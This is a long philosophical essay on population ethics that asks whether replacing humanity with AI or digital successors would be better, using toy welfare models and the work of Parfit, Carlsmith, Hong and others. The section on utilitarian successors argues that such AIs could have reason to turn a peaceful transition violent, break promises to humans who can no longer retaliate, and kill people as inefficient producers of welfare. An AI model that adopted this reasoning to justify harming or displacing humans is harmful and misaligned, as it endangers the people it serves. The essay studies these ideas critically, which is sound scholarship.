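Critics made the same point in the comments on Barnett's 2024 argument. They expect most future welfare to come from people or AIs who set out to create it, since computers designed to support good lives could hold far more welfare than computers designed for economic work. On this view, the amount of welfare depends mainly on how much of the universe is controlled by those who care about creating good lives, and hardly at all on how much the workers enjoy themselves.

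A simple model shows when they would be right. Let *f* be the share of resources that a civilisation spends on creating welfare, and let *E* be the welfare that each unit of resources yields when spent that way. The remaining resources go to other things, and each unit yields *b* as a by-product. The value of the civilisation, per unit of resources, is

(1 − *f*)*b* + *fE*.

Suppose humans spend 1% of their resources on creating welfare, and their use of the rest produces 1 unit of welfare as a by-product. Non-utilitarian successors spend nothing on creating welfare but enjoy their activities twice as much as humans do. Utilitarian successors spend all their resources on creating welfare.

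| Civilisation | *f* | *b* | Value if *E* = 10 | Value if *E* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1% | 1 | 1.09 | 10.99 |
| Successors with other aims | 0% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Utilitarian successors | 100% | none | 10 | 1,000 |

If *E*, the yield of deliberate effort, is only 10, Barnett's indifference to the successors' aims is nearly right. Successors with other aims are better than humans because they enjoy themselves more. If *E* is 1,000, humans are better, because 1% of their effort outweighs everything the successors enjoy. The order changes when *E* is 101.

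Humans don't come first in either column. Defending human control on the grounds that deliberate effort is enormously productive also gives a total utilitarian a reason to prefer dedicated utilitarians, who score about 91 times as much as humans when *E* is 1,000. Humans could close nearly all of this gap without dying out if they were generous enough to spend 99.99% of their resources on creating welfare, which would raise their score to 999.9.

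### How large the numbers might be

By one rough estimate from a related discussion, using a star's entire energy to produce good experiences would yield at least 10¹⁵ times as much welfare as ten billion happy humans living around it. If *E* exceeds *b* by a factor even roughly that large, the by-product is negligible and only *f* matters.

But that estimate compares computers with biological humans, and the successors would already be running on computers. If their ordinary work and leisure involved vast numbers of conscious digital minds, *b* might also be enormous. Barnett also points out that a being can pursue welfare selfishly. An AI that gives itself an intensely good experience adds as much to total welfare as one that gives someone else the same experience, so the model should count both under *f*. His critics reply that selfish beings have little reason to create others. Ten billion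 humans enjoying themselves would produce far less welfare than a galaxy could support. Barnett could use this point to argue against human control, since a small number of very rich humans may produce less welfare than a huge population of AIs who each consume less.

The by-product could also be negative. An AI civilisation might spend most of its time on production, and we know from factory farms how little producers may care about the beings they use. Fear and stress could be useful even in very intelligent workers. If successors with other aims had a by-product of −2, they would be worse than having no successors.

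The table assumes that unaligned AIs would put no effort into creating welfare, but they might put in some. Because value is linear in *f*, only the average share matters when we are uncertain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the successors would spend nothing on welfare and a 5% chance that they would spend 20%. The average is 1%, the same as for humans. With *E* at 1,000 and a by-product of 2, their expected value is 11.98, slightly more than ours. The successors therefore wouldn't have to be thoroughgoing utilitarians, or even likely to be utilitarians at all, for their expected value to exceed ours.

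One of Barnett's critics used a toy model to argue that we should expect less from unaligned AIs than from humans. In the model, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism, with equal weight. Utilitarianism therefore gets a thousandth of the resources. An unaligned AI draws its values at random from the same million. However many sets it draws, utilitarianism gets a millionth of the resources on average, because a larger draw is more likely to include utilitarianism but gives it a smaller share. On this model, anyone who cares about a value that humans already hold should prefer the current human values to a new random draw.

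Whether a thousandfold difference in *f* is decisive depends on *E*. If *E* were 1,000 and the by-products were the same as before, humans would score 1.999 and the successors 2.001. If *E* were a million, humans would score about 1,001 and the successors about 3.

Barnett doesn't think the draw would be random. He suggests that creating good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of conscious being might arrive at, much as different human civilisations separately built pyramids. He adds that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so our own descendants' values may drift away from it too. His critic replies that people probably become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that an AI may lack some of these traits. Human descendants would at least share these traits with us. This seems a good reason to expect a lower *f* from unaligned AIs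 than from humans, but not a basis for estimating how much lower.

### What utilitarian successors would do to living humans

If deliberate effort to increase welfare is very productive, a total utilitarian should want the successors to be utilitarians, though the people alive at the time may not want this.

In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the total utilitarian to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, often uses this example to explain why a powerful AI might kill everyone. The AI would kill us to turn the atoms in our bodies into paperclips, not because it hated us. Carlsmith argues that a total utilitarian with enough power has the same kind of reason to kill us, because human bodies are an inefficient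 way to produce pleasure. He calls utilitarianism "omnicidal", at least in theory.

In the running example, if people now alive are halfway through their lives, the rest of those lives will yield 300. Successors could use the same resources to produce about 890, enough for roughly 11 billion extra successors. Only 3.75 billion are needed to make Violent replacement better than Gradual replacement. Utilitarian successors who arrived during a peaceful transition would therefore have a reason to make it violent. They also would not respect the 0.01% share that Shulman and Bostrom suggest leaving to humans, unless it did more good with humans than anywhere else.

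The successors might have promised to let us live out our lives. Utilitarians have good reasons to keep promises when others need to trust them, but those reasons grow weaker as the other party loses the power to help or retaliate. Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone, so he would need successors who accept a limit on what they may do for the sake of welfare, which strict utilitarians would not.

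The comparison with paperclips is unfair in one respect, because happiness is good for the being who has it and a paperclip is good for nobody. Chappell's utilitarian also cares about each person separately, and so would regret killing us as a paperclip maximiser would not, but neither difference would prevent the killing.

Carlsmith thinks human ethics includes what he calls *niceness* as well as a view about the best use of matter. Part of niceness is giving some weight to what other agents want just because they want it. If we woke up in a civilisation of weak and peaceful aliens, their wish to live would be a reason not to kill them, even if we did not value the things they cared about. He suggests that we try to be the sort of beings whom aliens would not be afraid to create.

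Carlsmith rejects the pure preference utilitarian view that everyone's preferences should be given equal weight and added up, partly because it would count the preferences of sadists. He relies more on boundaries. In one of his examples, kind and law-abiding people spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Most of us would say that this is their business. A total utilitarian can't accept that answer, because the garages could be used to produce more happiness, and so could the hours that Jim, another of Carlsmith's characters, spends drunk watching bad television.

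Carlsmith uses the example to separate two fears about AI, that it will kill us and that it will steer the future towards things we don't value. Killing us is plainly wrong under ordinary morality, which gives much less reason to object to peaceful neighbours with odd tastes. For someone choosing successors, nice ones with odd tastes would be safer for living humans, while strict utilitarians would produce more welfare. In the running example, a total utilitarian would choose by comparing a loss of 300 with the welfare the stricter successors could add.

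### Replacing the replacements

Utilitarian successors would have to apply the same test to themselves. Suppose a new kind of mind could get 10% more welfare from the same resources. In the running example, replacing the successors before their lives began would raise total welfare from 16,000 to 17,600, and another improvement of the same size would raise it to 19,360. Successors who valued their own survival or culture for its own sake could stop at any point, but strict utilitarians would have to accept each replacement for the same reason that had justified replacing humanity.

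The successors might even have to accept being replaced in the middle of their lives. A successor halfway through a life worth 80 units of welfare has 40 still to come. If new minds would get 44 from the same resources, replacing it raises the total by 4. If better minds kept arriving quickly enough, no one would ever live a full life, even though each replacement would raise the total. A utilitarian who counts the interruption of someone's plans as an extra harm, as Chappell suggests, would require a larger improvement but wouldn't reject every replacement.

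Each handover also carries a risk that the new minds will not care about welfare. With *E* at 1,000, suppose there is a 10% chance that the replacements score only 2. The handover would then be worth making only if the replacements were at least about 11% more efficient than the present successors. If the successors ignored this risk and made ten such handovers, the chance that beings who cared about welfare were still in control would be about 35%. Christiano's scheme faces the same difficulty, because a civilisation that hands control to a successor without checking what that successor would hand it to might as well choose at random.

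Careful utilitarian successors would therefore skip most of the intermediate stages and replace themselves only once they had a design they didn't expect to improve on much. That design might not include any utilitarians, because moral reasoning takes resources and a mind built only to enjoy itself could do without it. Unconscious machines could maintain the computers and guard them against accidents.

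## How the answer changes with the theory of population

Utilitarian successors would keep letting more efficient minds replace them because they rank outcomes by total welfare. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zeren asks how people who rank outcomes this way can argue against human extinction if digital minds would produce more welfare. One commenter concedes that anyone who holds this view probably has to accept something like the argument "in the limit".

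We could also keep welfarism and combine welfare in some other way. A *population axiology* is a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. Let *W* be the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, *N* the number of people in billions, and *P* the part of *W* that belongs to people now alive. Successors count as people here. The main theories are then easy to state:

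- *Total utilitarianism* ranks outcomes by *W*.
- *Average utilitarianism* ranks them by *W*/*N*.
- *Critical-level utilitarianism* ranks them by *W* − *cN*. The critical level, *c*, is the welfare a new life must exceed before its addition makes the world better.
- *Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The simplest version counts only present people and ranks outcomes by *P*.

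| Theory | Formula | Continue | Gradual replacement | Violent replacement | Empty extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *W* | 6,000 | 16,600 | 16,300 | 600 |
| Average | *W*/*N* | 60 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 60 |
| Critical level 70 | *W* − 70*N* | −1,000 | 1,900 | 1,600 | −100 |
| Critical level 85 | *W* − 85*N* | −2,500 | −1,250 | −1,550 | −250 |
| Present people only | *P* | 600 | 600 | 300 | 600 |

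The two critical levels are illustrative, and scores can be compared only within a row. Continue never ranks first outright, and Violent replacement ranks above it in every row except the last.

### Sidgwick and the total

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody has to die early in this case, so it corresponds to Empty extinction in the running example. Sidgwick raises it while discussing celibacy, where he thinks that one person may choose to stay childless because there is no danger of everyone else doing the same.

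Sidgwick adds that his verdict depends on the common belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. Elsewhere in the book, he says it would be arbitrary to leave out the pleasure of any sentient being. His condemnation therefore applies to a refusal to reproduce that leaves the world to less happy creatures. If the refusal made room for happier ones, as in Gradual replacement, his reason for calling it a crime would no longer apply.

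Sidgwick also noticed that utilitarians had never properly asked whether to maximise total or average happiness. Economists who followed Malthus often assumed that the best population was the one with the highest average. Sidgwick argued that we should instead maximise the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, which equals *W*. Adding people can then be better even if everyone already alive becomes less happy, as long as the newcomers' happiness exceeds the loss. He admitted that such exactness looks absurd when we can measure happiness only roughly, but thought we should still know what we are trying to estimate. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist Quiggin (2026) counts this passage among three errors by Sidgwick that misdirected the utilitarian tradition.

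The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the *Repugnant Conclusion*, as Parfit (2017) calls it in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. This is the claim that for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. Parfit once described such people as never suffering but having nothing except muzak and potatoes. In a later version, as Mogensen reports, the larger population consists of animals with slight pleasures, like cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun.

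The future humans in Continue have a total welfare of 5,400 billion points. If successors had lives worth only 1 point each, just over 5,400 billion of them would have a higher total. Total utilitarians should then prefer these successors, who might be contented lizards or their digital equivalent, to 90 billion flourishing people.

Some total utilitarians, including Tännsjö, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Others can avoid it by adopting the lexical version of the theory, on which no quantity of trivial pleasure outweighs goods such as autonomy or a meaningful life. That version would not favour replacing humans with successors whose lives were trivial, but it would if the successors also had more autonomy and more meaningful lives than we do.

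### Averages

Under average utilitarianism, Empty extinction ties with Continue because future humans would be exactly as happy as present ones. If future humans each had a welfare of 61, Continue would be better, with an average of 60.9 compared with 60. If they each had a welfare of 59, the average under Continue would be 59.1, so it would be better for humanity to end than to go on with lives almost as good as ours.

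Average utilitarianism doesn't rule out replacing people with happier beings. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness will soon rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining Fervia and will raise the average. Narveson calls this reasoning "balderdash", since no existing Fervian will be any happier. In Gradual replacement, the average rises from 60 to 79 in the same way. In Violent replacement, it rises even though present people lose half of their lifetime welfare.

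Average utilitarianism does rule out replacement by beings who are more numerous but worse off. If the 200 billion successors had a welfare of 40, Gradual replacement would still have the higher total, at 8,600 against 6,000. But its average would be 41, compared with 60 for Continue. An average utilitarian would also never prefer the lizards.

These figures leave out everyone who has already died. Suppose 100 billion people lived before us, with an average welfare of 20. The average over all of history is then 40 in Continue and 23.6 in Empty extinction, so human survival is much better. The difference comes entirely from how well past people lived, which seems irrelevant to whether we should have children.

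Average utilitarianism can also imply that it would be better to create miserable lives. In Parfit's case of Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and any children they have would suffer slightly less than they do. Having children would raise the average, so the theory implies that it would be better to have them. Most philosophers who work on population find this extremely implausible.

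Mogensen notes that we might be in a similar position. Most of the animals that have ever lived on land were wild, and their average welfare may be negative. Suppose there were 1,000 billion such animals at −10, along with the 10 billion people now alive. Adding 90 billion future humans at −5 would raise the average from −9.3 to −9.0, so human survival would count as an improvement even though every future human would have a life worse than nothing.

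People outside philosophy seem less troubled by this than one might expect. When Mogensen and his colleagues showed participants concrete examples of populations, the participants tended to approve of adding unhappy lives that raised the average. When asked about the idea in the abstract, they were mildly against it, giving it a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral.

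Averaging has this effect in happy worlds too. If we start with only our 10 billion present people at 60, adding one billion people at −10 gives an average of 53.6, while adding 90 billion people at 50 gives 51. By this standard, it would be better to create a billion people with bad lives than 90 billion with good ones. Philosophers call this kind of result the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

*Variable value theories* are a compromise between totals and averages. They multiply the average by a number that grows with the population but eventually levels off. If we use *N*/(*N* + 100), for example, Continue scores 30 and Empty extinction 5.5, so they no longer tie. Gradual and Violent replacement score 53.5 and 52.6, so they still come first and second. When the population is already very large, adding people barely changes the multiplier, so the problems with average utilitarianism return.

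### Critical levels

With a critical level of 70, each life contributes its welfare minus 70. A human life at 60 counts as −10, even though it is good for the person who lives it. The 90 billion future humans in Continue therefore subtract 900 from the total, so Empty extinction is better. Successors at 80 contribute 10 each, or 2,000 in all, so Gradual replacement is better still. With a critical level of 85, the successors also make the world worse, and the best option is to add nobody.

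No critical level makes Continue the best of the four options. Continue beats Empty extinction only if the level is below 60, but it beats Gradual replacement only if the level is above about 96. A level high enough to favour humans over successors because there would be fewer humans is also high enough to favour having neither.

Critical-level utilitarianism favors Continue more when the successors are worse off. With 200 billion successors at a welfare level of 40 and a critical level of 30, future humans would contribute 2,700 and successors 2,000, so Continue would rank first. A positive critical level also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse.

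Another reason to adopt a positive critical level is that it favours long, unified lives. One life worth 10 is better than two shorter lives worth 5 each, because the critical level is subtracted only once. Mogensen applies this to a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which emulated human minds do most work by making copies of themselves that last for minutes or hours. Suppose we divided each successor's life into 80 such copies, each a separate individual with a welfare of 1. Total welfare would still be 16,000, but with a critical level of 70 the copies would contribute about −1.1 million. A critical-level utilitarian could therefore consider such an economy a moral catastrophe even if a total utilitarian thought it was flourishing.

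But it is hard to believe that happy people make the world worse. With a critical level of 70, Continue scores −1,000, so it would be better if no one had ever existed than if 100 billion people lived at 60. The Sadistic Conclusion also returns. Adding 90 billion people at 60 lowers the score by 900, while adding one billion people at −100 lowers it by only 170, so it would be better to create the billion people in agony than the 90 billion who were glad to be alive.

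The same theory affects the earlier argument about wild animals. If the critical level is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, nearly all animals probably fall below it, even if their lives are worth living. By destroying their habitats, humans would then improve the world, which would count in favour of human survival.

Some defenders avoid this by setting a lower level for animals with less sense of their own past and future, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. But a large enough number of ants with barely good lives would then be better than any human population. The case for replacing us would also be stronger if our successors lived only in the present than if they could remember their lives and plan for the future. Successors at 80 who lived only in the present would contribute 16,000 instead of 2,000, while future humans would still subtract 900.

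### Making people happy

Narveson denied that utilitarians have any duty to create happy people. He understood the classical theory as the claim that everyone should be as happy as possible, meaning that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. On this reading, we can break the duty only by failing somebody. A childless couple have not failed to make their son happy, because they have no son. Similarly, a duty to keep promises doesn't require making as many promises as possible.

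Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people," a line Pummer discusses in *Adding Happy People*. Smart had said that he would prefer a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste, not morality.

The last row of the table applies this idea in its simplest form. Present people have a total welfare of 600 in every option except Violent replacement, which halves it. On this view, we have no duty to make room for successors, however happy they would be, and a strong reason not to kill anyone for their sake. This is the only row in which Violent replacement is worse than Continue.

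The row also implies that a peaceful end to humanity would involve no moral loss. Narveson accepted something close to this. At the end of his article, he says that, on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people in it would not as such be morally better than one without. A total utilitarian can accept step 3 of the argument and still think that humanity's end would involve great losses. Narveson's view, by contrast, supports the claim that we have no duty to end humanity, but that nothing of moral importance need be lost if we did so peacefully.

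Because the options tie, a small benefit to present people is enough to favour extinction. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that would make everyone alive better off but infertile. If the pill raised present people's welfare from 60 to 61, Empty extinction would score 610 and Continue 600. Total utilitarians would weigh the gain of 10 against a loss of 5,400. In Parfit's version, everyone chooses to live for a thousand years without having children, after which history ends. He thinks this outcome would probably be very much worse than one with future people, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years.

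In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) defends neutrality against McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. She agrees with him that merely possible people matter for their own sake, and that having a happy life benefits a person. But she holds that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists at some time in that outcome. So she counts the losses of the people killed in Violent replacement, but not those of the 90 billion people who miss out on good lives in Empty extinction, because they never exist in that outcome.

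Roberts also worries that if extinction is the worst outcome, preventing it might justify making life much worse for people who already exist. Her own neutrality applies only when other things are equal and no available alternative would be even better for the additional people.

### Happy and miserable children

A theory that counted only present people would allow them to create any amount of misery after their deaths. Narveson rejected such a theory. He argued that a couple who know their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it, because if they did, the child would exist and they would have failed to prevent its suffering. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick 2014) defends the resulting *procreation asymmetry*, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that won't be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would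 be worth living.

McMahan thinks a possible child's happiness should count if its misery does, the view that led Singer to accept replaceability. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the outcome that is bad for it, while the happy child never exists in the outcome where it misses out. This difference makes the asymmetry consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that existence matters in this way. Pummer thinks all attempts to defend the asymmetry fail, and that we have about as much reason to settle other planets with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable lives.

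The asymmetry also seems to favour an empty world. The philosopher Nils Holtug points out that if people go on having children, at least a few of those children will surely be miserable. Their misery counts against creating them, and the happiness of the other children doesn't offset it. Suppose 1% of the future humans in Continue had lives at −10. If we add the welfare of miserable future people to *P* and ignore the happy ones, Continue scores 591 and Empty extinction 600. Unlike negative utilitarianism, this view ignores suffering in lives that are worth living, but both views favour Empty extinction here.

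Mogensen thinks this argument is mistaken because it assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad. Suppose one person exists, with a welfare level of 5. By neutrality, adding two people at 1 each does not make the world worse. But it seems better for those two people to be at −1 and 5 than at 1 each, since one gains more than the other loses. If adding people at −1 and 5 made the world worse, adding them at 1 each would too. So adding a miserable person together with a happy one need not make the world worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding good lives can cancel out something bad that comes with them.

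Defenders of neutrality usually say that a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without that person. Broome shows the problem with calling the two worlds exactly as good. Adding someone at wellbeing level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would each be exactly as good as adding nobody, and therefore exactly as good as each other, even though the person would be better off at 6.

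Greedy neutrality has a disturbing consequence for Violent replacement. Consider two intermediate outcomes:

| Outcome | 10 billion present people | 200 billion successors |
|---|---|---|
| Empty extinction | 60 | none |
| Poor successors | 60 | 1 |
| Equality | 30 | 30 |
| Violent replacement | 30 | 80 |

Adding the poor successors doesn't make the world worse than Empty extinction, because their lives are worth living. Equality is better than the world with poor successors, because the same people exist, everyone is equally well off, and total welfare rises from 800 to 6,300. Violent replacement is better than Equality, because the successors gain and no one loses. So Violent replacement isn't worse than Empty extinction, even though it cuts ten billion lives short.

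The formula that counts only present people avoids this result, but it does so by ignoring the successors even when comparing outcomes in which they all exist. A defender of greedy neutrality who wants to condemn the killing would need a separate moral rule against it. Greedy neutrality also makes it harder to argue that humanity should survive. Adding good lives can prevent a gain from making an outcome better, just as it can prevent a loss from making it worse, so Continue might not be better than Empty extinction even if it made present people happier.

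### Different people in different futures

Person-affecting views have difficulty with choices that determine who will exist, which is known as the *non-identity problem*. In one of Parfit's examples, Clare can conceive a child now who would live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who would live to 80. If she doesn't wait, her child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, since he would then never have existed. Most people still think she should wait.

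The non-identity problem also arises on a larger scale, as in Shiller's example of burning fossil fuels. Even small changes to people's lives affect when they conceive children, and therefore which children they have, so after enough time everyone alive would owe their existence to the energy policy chosen now. If a policy is bad only when it is worse for someone, then a cheap policy that ruins the climate for these later people isn't bad, because they would never have existed without it.

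Suppose such a policy gave each present person one extra point and replaced the 90 billion future people at 60 with 90 billion different people at 5. Total welfare would fall from 6,000 to 1,060, but present people's welfare would rise from 600 to 610, so the policy would be better if only they counted. The philosopher David Boonin accepts that such a policy would make things much worse, but denies that it would be wrong. Parfit finds it much more plausible to give up the principle that an act is wrong only if it is worse for someone.

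Parfit suggests that if the same number of people will exist either way, it would be better for the people with better lives to exist. That explains why Clare should wait, but it also supports replacing 90 billion future humans at a welfare level of 60 with 90 billion successors at 80, since the number of lives would be the same and the lives would be better. One can object that Clare's case is different because both of her possible children are human, or because she has already decided to be a parent. Neither difference shows why welfare should matter less in a machine, and a welfarist has no obvious way to explain why it should.

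Many philosophers hold a weaker position, which Parfit calls a Two-Tier View. On this view, we have some reason to prefer better-off future people, but we have a stronger reason to avoid making particular people worse off. This could count against replacement when present people must make sacrifices for it, though in Gradual replacement they lose nothing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, if we give up the person-affecting idea and adopt the total theory, we can explain why Clare should wait, but we face the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit hoped to avoid both the nonidentity problem and the Repugnant Conclusion with a *wide* person-affecting principle, which treats existence as something that can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. He died in January 2017, before writing the conclusion of his draft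 paper on the principle.

### What the impossibility theorems show

*An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) proves that no welfarist theory can keep all the attractive features of these views and avoid all their problems. Any welfarist theory that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three conclusions that most people find very hard to accept. Two of them are the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. The third is that a perfectly equal population can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

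The conditions seem plausible. One is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other. Another is that if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still. The last is that, if the numbers are large enough, adding many very happy people and one slightly unhappy person is at least as good as adding the same number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

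*Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a simpler proof that shows more clearly how reasonable assumptions lead to trouble. It assumes that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a small loss of welfare per person. Suppose we start with 90 billion people at welfare level 60 and double the population each time welfare falls by one point. After 59 steps, there are about 5 × 10²⁸ people at level 1. If no step makes the world worse, the final population is at least as good as the first. The proof doesn't assume that numbers can make up for a large loss, but the small losses add up to one. Humanity could reach the same result by being replaced repeatedly, each time by a much larger and slightly less happy population.

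To stop the series, one has to say either that at some step even an enormous increase in numbers can't make up for one lost point, or that a series of steps can make things worse overall even if no single step does. Both positions are possible, but both are hard to accept.

Total utilitarians can't escape the impossibility results just by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves a stronger theorem that doesn't require a theory to avoid that conclusion. Roughly, it requires only that lives barely worth living can't always make up for both the loss of very happy lives and the addition of terrible ones. Total utilitarianism fails this requirement. Ten billion people at −100 and about 7,000 billion at 1 have the same total welfare as the 100 billion people in Continue, so by its standard, adding another billion people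 at 1 would make their world better than Continue.

The theorems mean that someone who rejects total utilitarianism because one of its conclusions is hard to believe can't expect to find a welfarist alternative with no such conclusion. They have to decide which conclusion is hardest to accept. A person who finds replacement worse than the non-identity problem, for example, has a reason to prefer Narveson's view, but will then have to respond to the case of Clare. The theorems don't show that every theory is equally bad. They also don't show that humanity should go extinct or be replaced, since none of their conditions is about extinction.

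Adding other values, such as fairness or diversity, doesn't automatically help. If two populations are equal in those respects, we still have to compare them by welfare, and the same conflict can return. Parfit wrote in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, a reply to Narveson, that these difficulties face most people who give any weight to a utilitarian principle, not only utilitarians.

Knutsson is less impressed by the supposed paradoxes of population ethics, because many of them depend on intuitions that not everyone shares. Someone who lacks the intuition behind one of Arrhenius's conditions can reject that condition without much regret. But the resulting theory may seem very counterintuitive to anyone who has the intuition, including some of the people whose future would depend on the theory.

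## Replies that value more than the sum of welfare

Arrhenius's theorems are about welfarist theories, so one response is to give up welfarism and hold that things other than welfare can make an outcome better or worse. Another is to give up impartiality and let it matter *whose* welfare it is. Either change can help answer the argument for replacement. But a view that gives us reason to protect the people now alive may give us little reason to protect the species, and vice versa.

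### A fair share for the human group

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to change utilitarianism as little as possible. He thinks rights and other values may well count against replacing humanity, but he wants an argument that would also persuade welfarists, because a group of welfarists who thought replacement was obligatory could endanger humanity.

Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. On most theories, swapping one human for those ten improves the world. If every such swap is an improvement, repeating it until no humans are left leads to the best world in the series. *Prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, doesn't avoid this conclusion. It gives less weight to each newcomer's extra happiness, but ten flourishing individuals still count for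 more than one.

Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off *groups*. We add up the welfare within each group, apply a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, and then add the results:

value = *g*(welfare of successors) + *g*(welfare of humans).

Once the successors have an enormous amount of welfare between them, giving them another unit does little good. The same resources can do more good among humans, even while producing less welfare. One of Hong's supporting cases is a choice between protecting the last 100 polar bears and building a mall on their habitat, which would produce twice as much welfare for humans. People who would save the bears usually say that biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. Hong thinks fairness to a group with very little welfare can explain the same judgement.

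If *g* is the square root, the best division gives humans a share of *h*/(*h* + *s*), where *h* is what all the resources would yield if they went to humans and *s* is what they would yield if they went to successors. That share is 5,400/21,400, or about 25%, in the running example, and about 0.1% if successors are 1,000 times as efficient as humans. If *g* is the logarithm, humans get half the resources, however efficient the successors are.

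These figures leave out a group's past, which Hong thinks should also count. On his view, if ancient Egyptians had a golden age, that is a reason to give a chocolate bar to a non-Egyptian today instead of an equally well-off Egyptian. He regards this as a merit because it helps make sense of reparations. But then the welfare that humans have already enjoyed counts against future humans. Present people have 600 in the running example, and the 100 billion people who lived before us, at an average of 20, had 2,000.

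| Human welfare counted so far | Humans' share (square root) | Humans' share (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% |
| Present people | 17% | 44% |
| Present and past people | 0% | 26% |

With the square root, counting past welfare is enough to bring back full replacement. The problem is worse if our successors are more efficient. If they were 1,000 times as efficient as humans, future humans would get nothing once our group's welfare so far exceeded 5.4 points, and present people alone have 600. Hong could use a function that flattens faster, but he would then have to choose it for the answer it gives. He could also ignore the past, but he would then have to give up his account of reparations.

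The result also depends on how we draw the groups. If everyone is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone is in one group, it becomes something like total utilitarianism. Hong suggests using divisions that help explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries and might also separate different kinds of super-beneficiary. Shiller's reply that designed beings could be more varied than humans then becomes a problem, because 99 distinct kinds of successor would leave humans with 1% even on the logarithmic version.

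Suppose a population with a total welfare of 1,000 splits into two groups because people with hair start to oppress bald people very slightly. With the square root, the value would jump from about 32 to nearly 45, which is absurd. To avoid this, Hong holds that we can't rank worlds that contain different groups, so Continue is neither better nor worse than Gradual replacement. But humans already exist, so a world in which successors replace us contains the same two groups as one in which they share with us, and sharing is better. On this theory, replacement is wrong because sharing is available. If sharing weren't available, the theory wouldn't settle whether replacement is wrong.

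Hong accepts that the sum of welfare may be greatest without humans, but denies that the outcome with the greatest sum is the best, so he blocks step 3 for both kinds of replacement. However, enough extra successors would still outweigh his objection to killing. If we use the square root and count only present people's welfare on the human side, about 23 billion extra successors would make Violent replacement better than Gradual replacement, compared with 3.75 billion under total utilitarianism.

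A utilitarian will answer that groups don't feel anything. Hong's theory counts only welfare, but it gives the same benefit more weight in one person's life than in another's because of the group each belongs to. This looks especially bad in a case Hong describes, where a few royals live in luxury and everyone else has a life barely worth living, but there are so many of these other people that they have more welfare as a group. His theory can favour adding one mediocre life to the royal family over doubling the welfare of everyone else. He suggests either calculating group welfare differently or accepting this result for the sake of human survival.

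### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick denies that a person's future happiness is a reason to create that person, so he needs another explanation of why extinction would be bad. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he proposes that humanity has final value, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures do. We respond properly to such things by being disposed to preserve them.

If he is right, step 4 is false even when the successors are happy, because something valuable for its own sake has been lost. Whether step 3 is also false depends on how large that value is. Continue scores 10,600 points less than Gradual replacement, so if we add humanity's final value to the sum of welfare, Continue is better only if that value exceeds 10,600 points. That is almost twice the total welfare of all 90 billion future humans. A value that large would also make human survival better than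 Empty extinction even if every one of those people had a life at −117.

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, quotes Frick as saying that humanity's value is a reason to keep it "in a flourishing state", not just to keep it going. Frick thinks that if future lives weren't worth living, other considerations would presumably outweigh or cancel this reason.

Fanciullo objects that nobody can say when this would happen. Suppose the 90 billion future people all have lives at 1, so that survival is better than extinction. We then lower their lives to −1, one at a time, until the sum is −90. Fanciullo expects Frick to agree that survival is now worse than extinction, so the ranking must have changed at some point. For someone who counts only welfare, it changes when the sum falls below zero. If humanity's existence adds 30 points, it changes at −30, when 60 billion people have lives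 at −1 and 30 billion have lives at 1. But there seems to be no reason to pick 30 over 10 or 80.

One answer is that humanity's value disappears once total welfare turns negative. Fanciullo replies that this value would then decide only the case in which total welfare is exactly zero, so it can hardly be worth much. Another answer is that, in the middle of the series, survival and extinction are only roughly comparable, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. There would still have to be a first case in which survival was definitely worse, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to find it. He concedes that these replies don't prove that humanity has no additional value.

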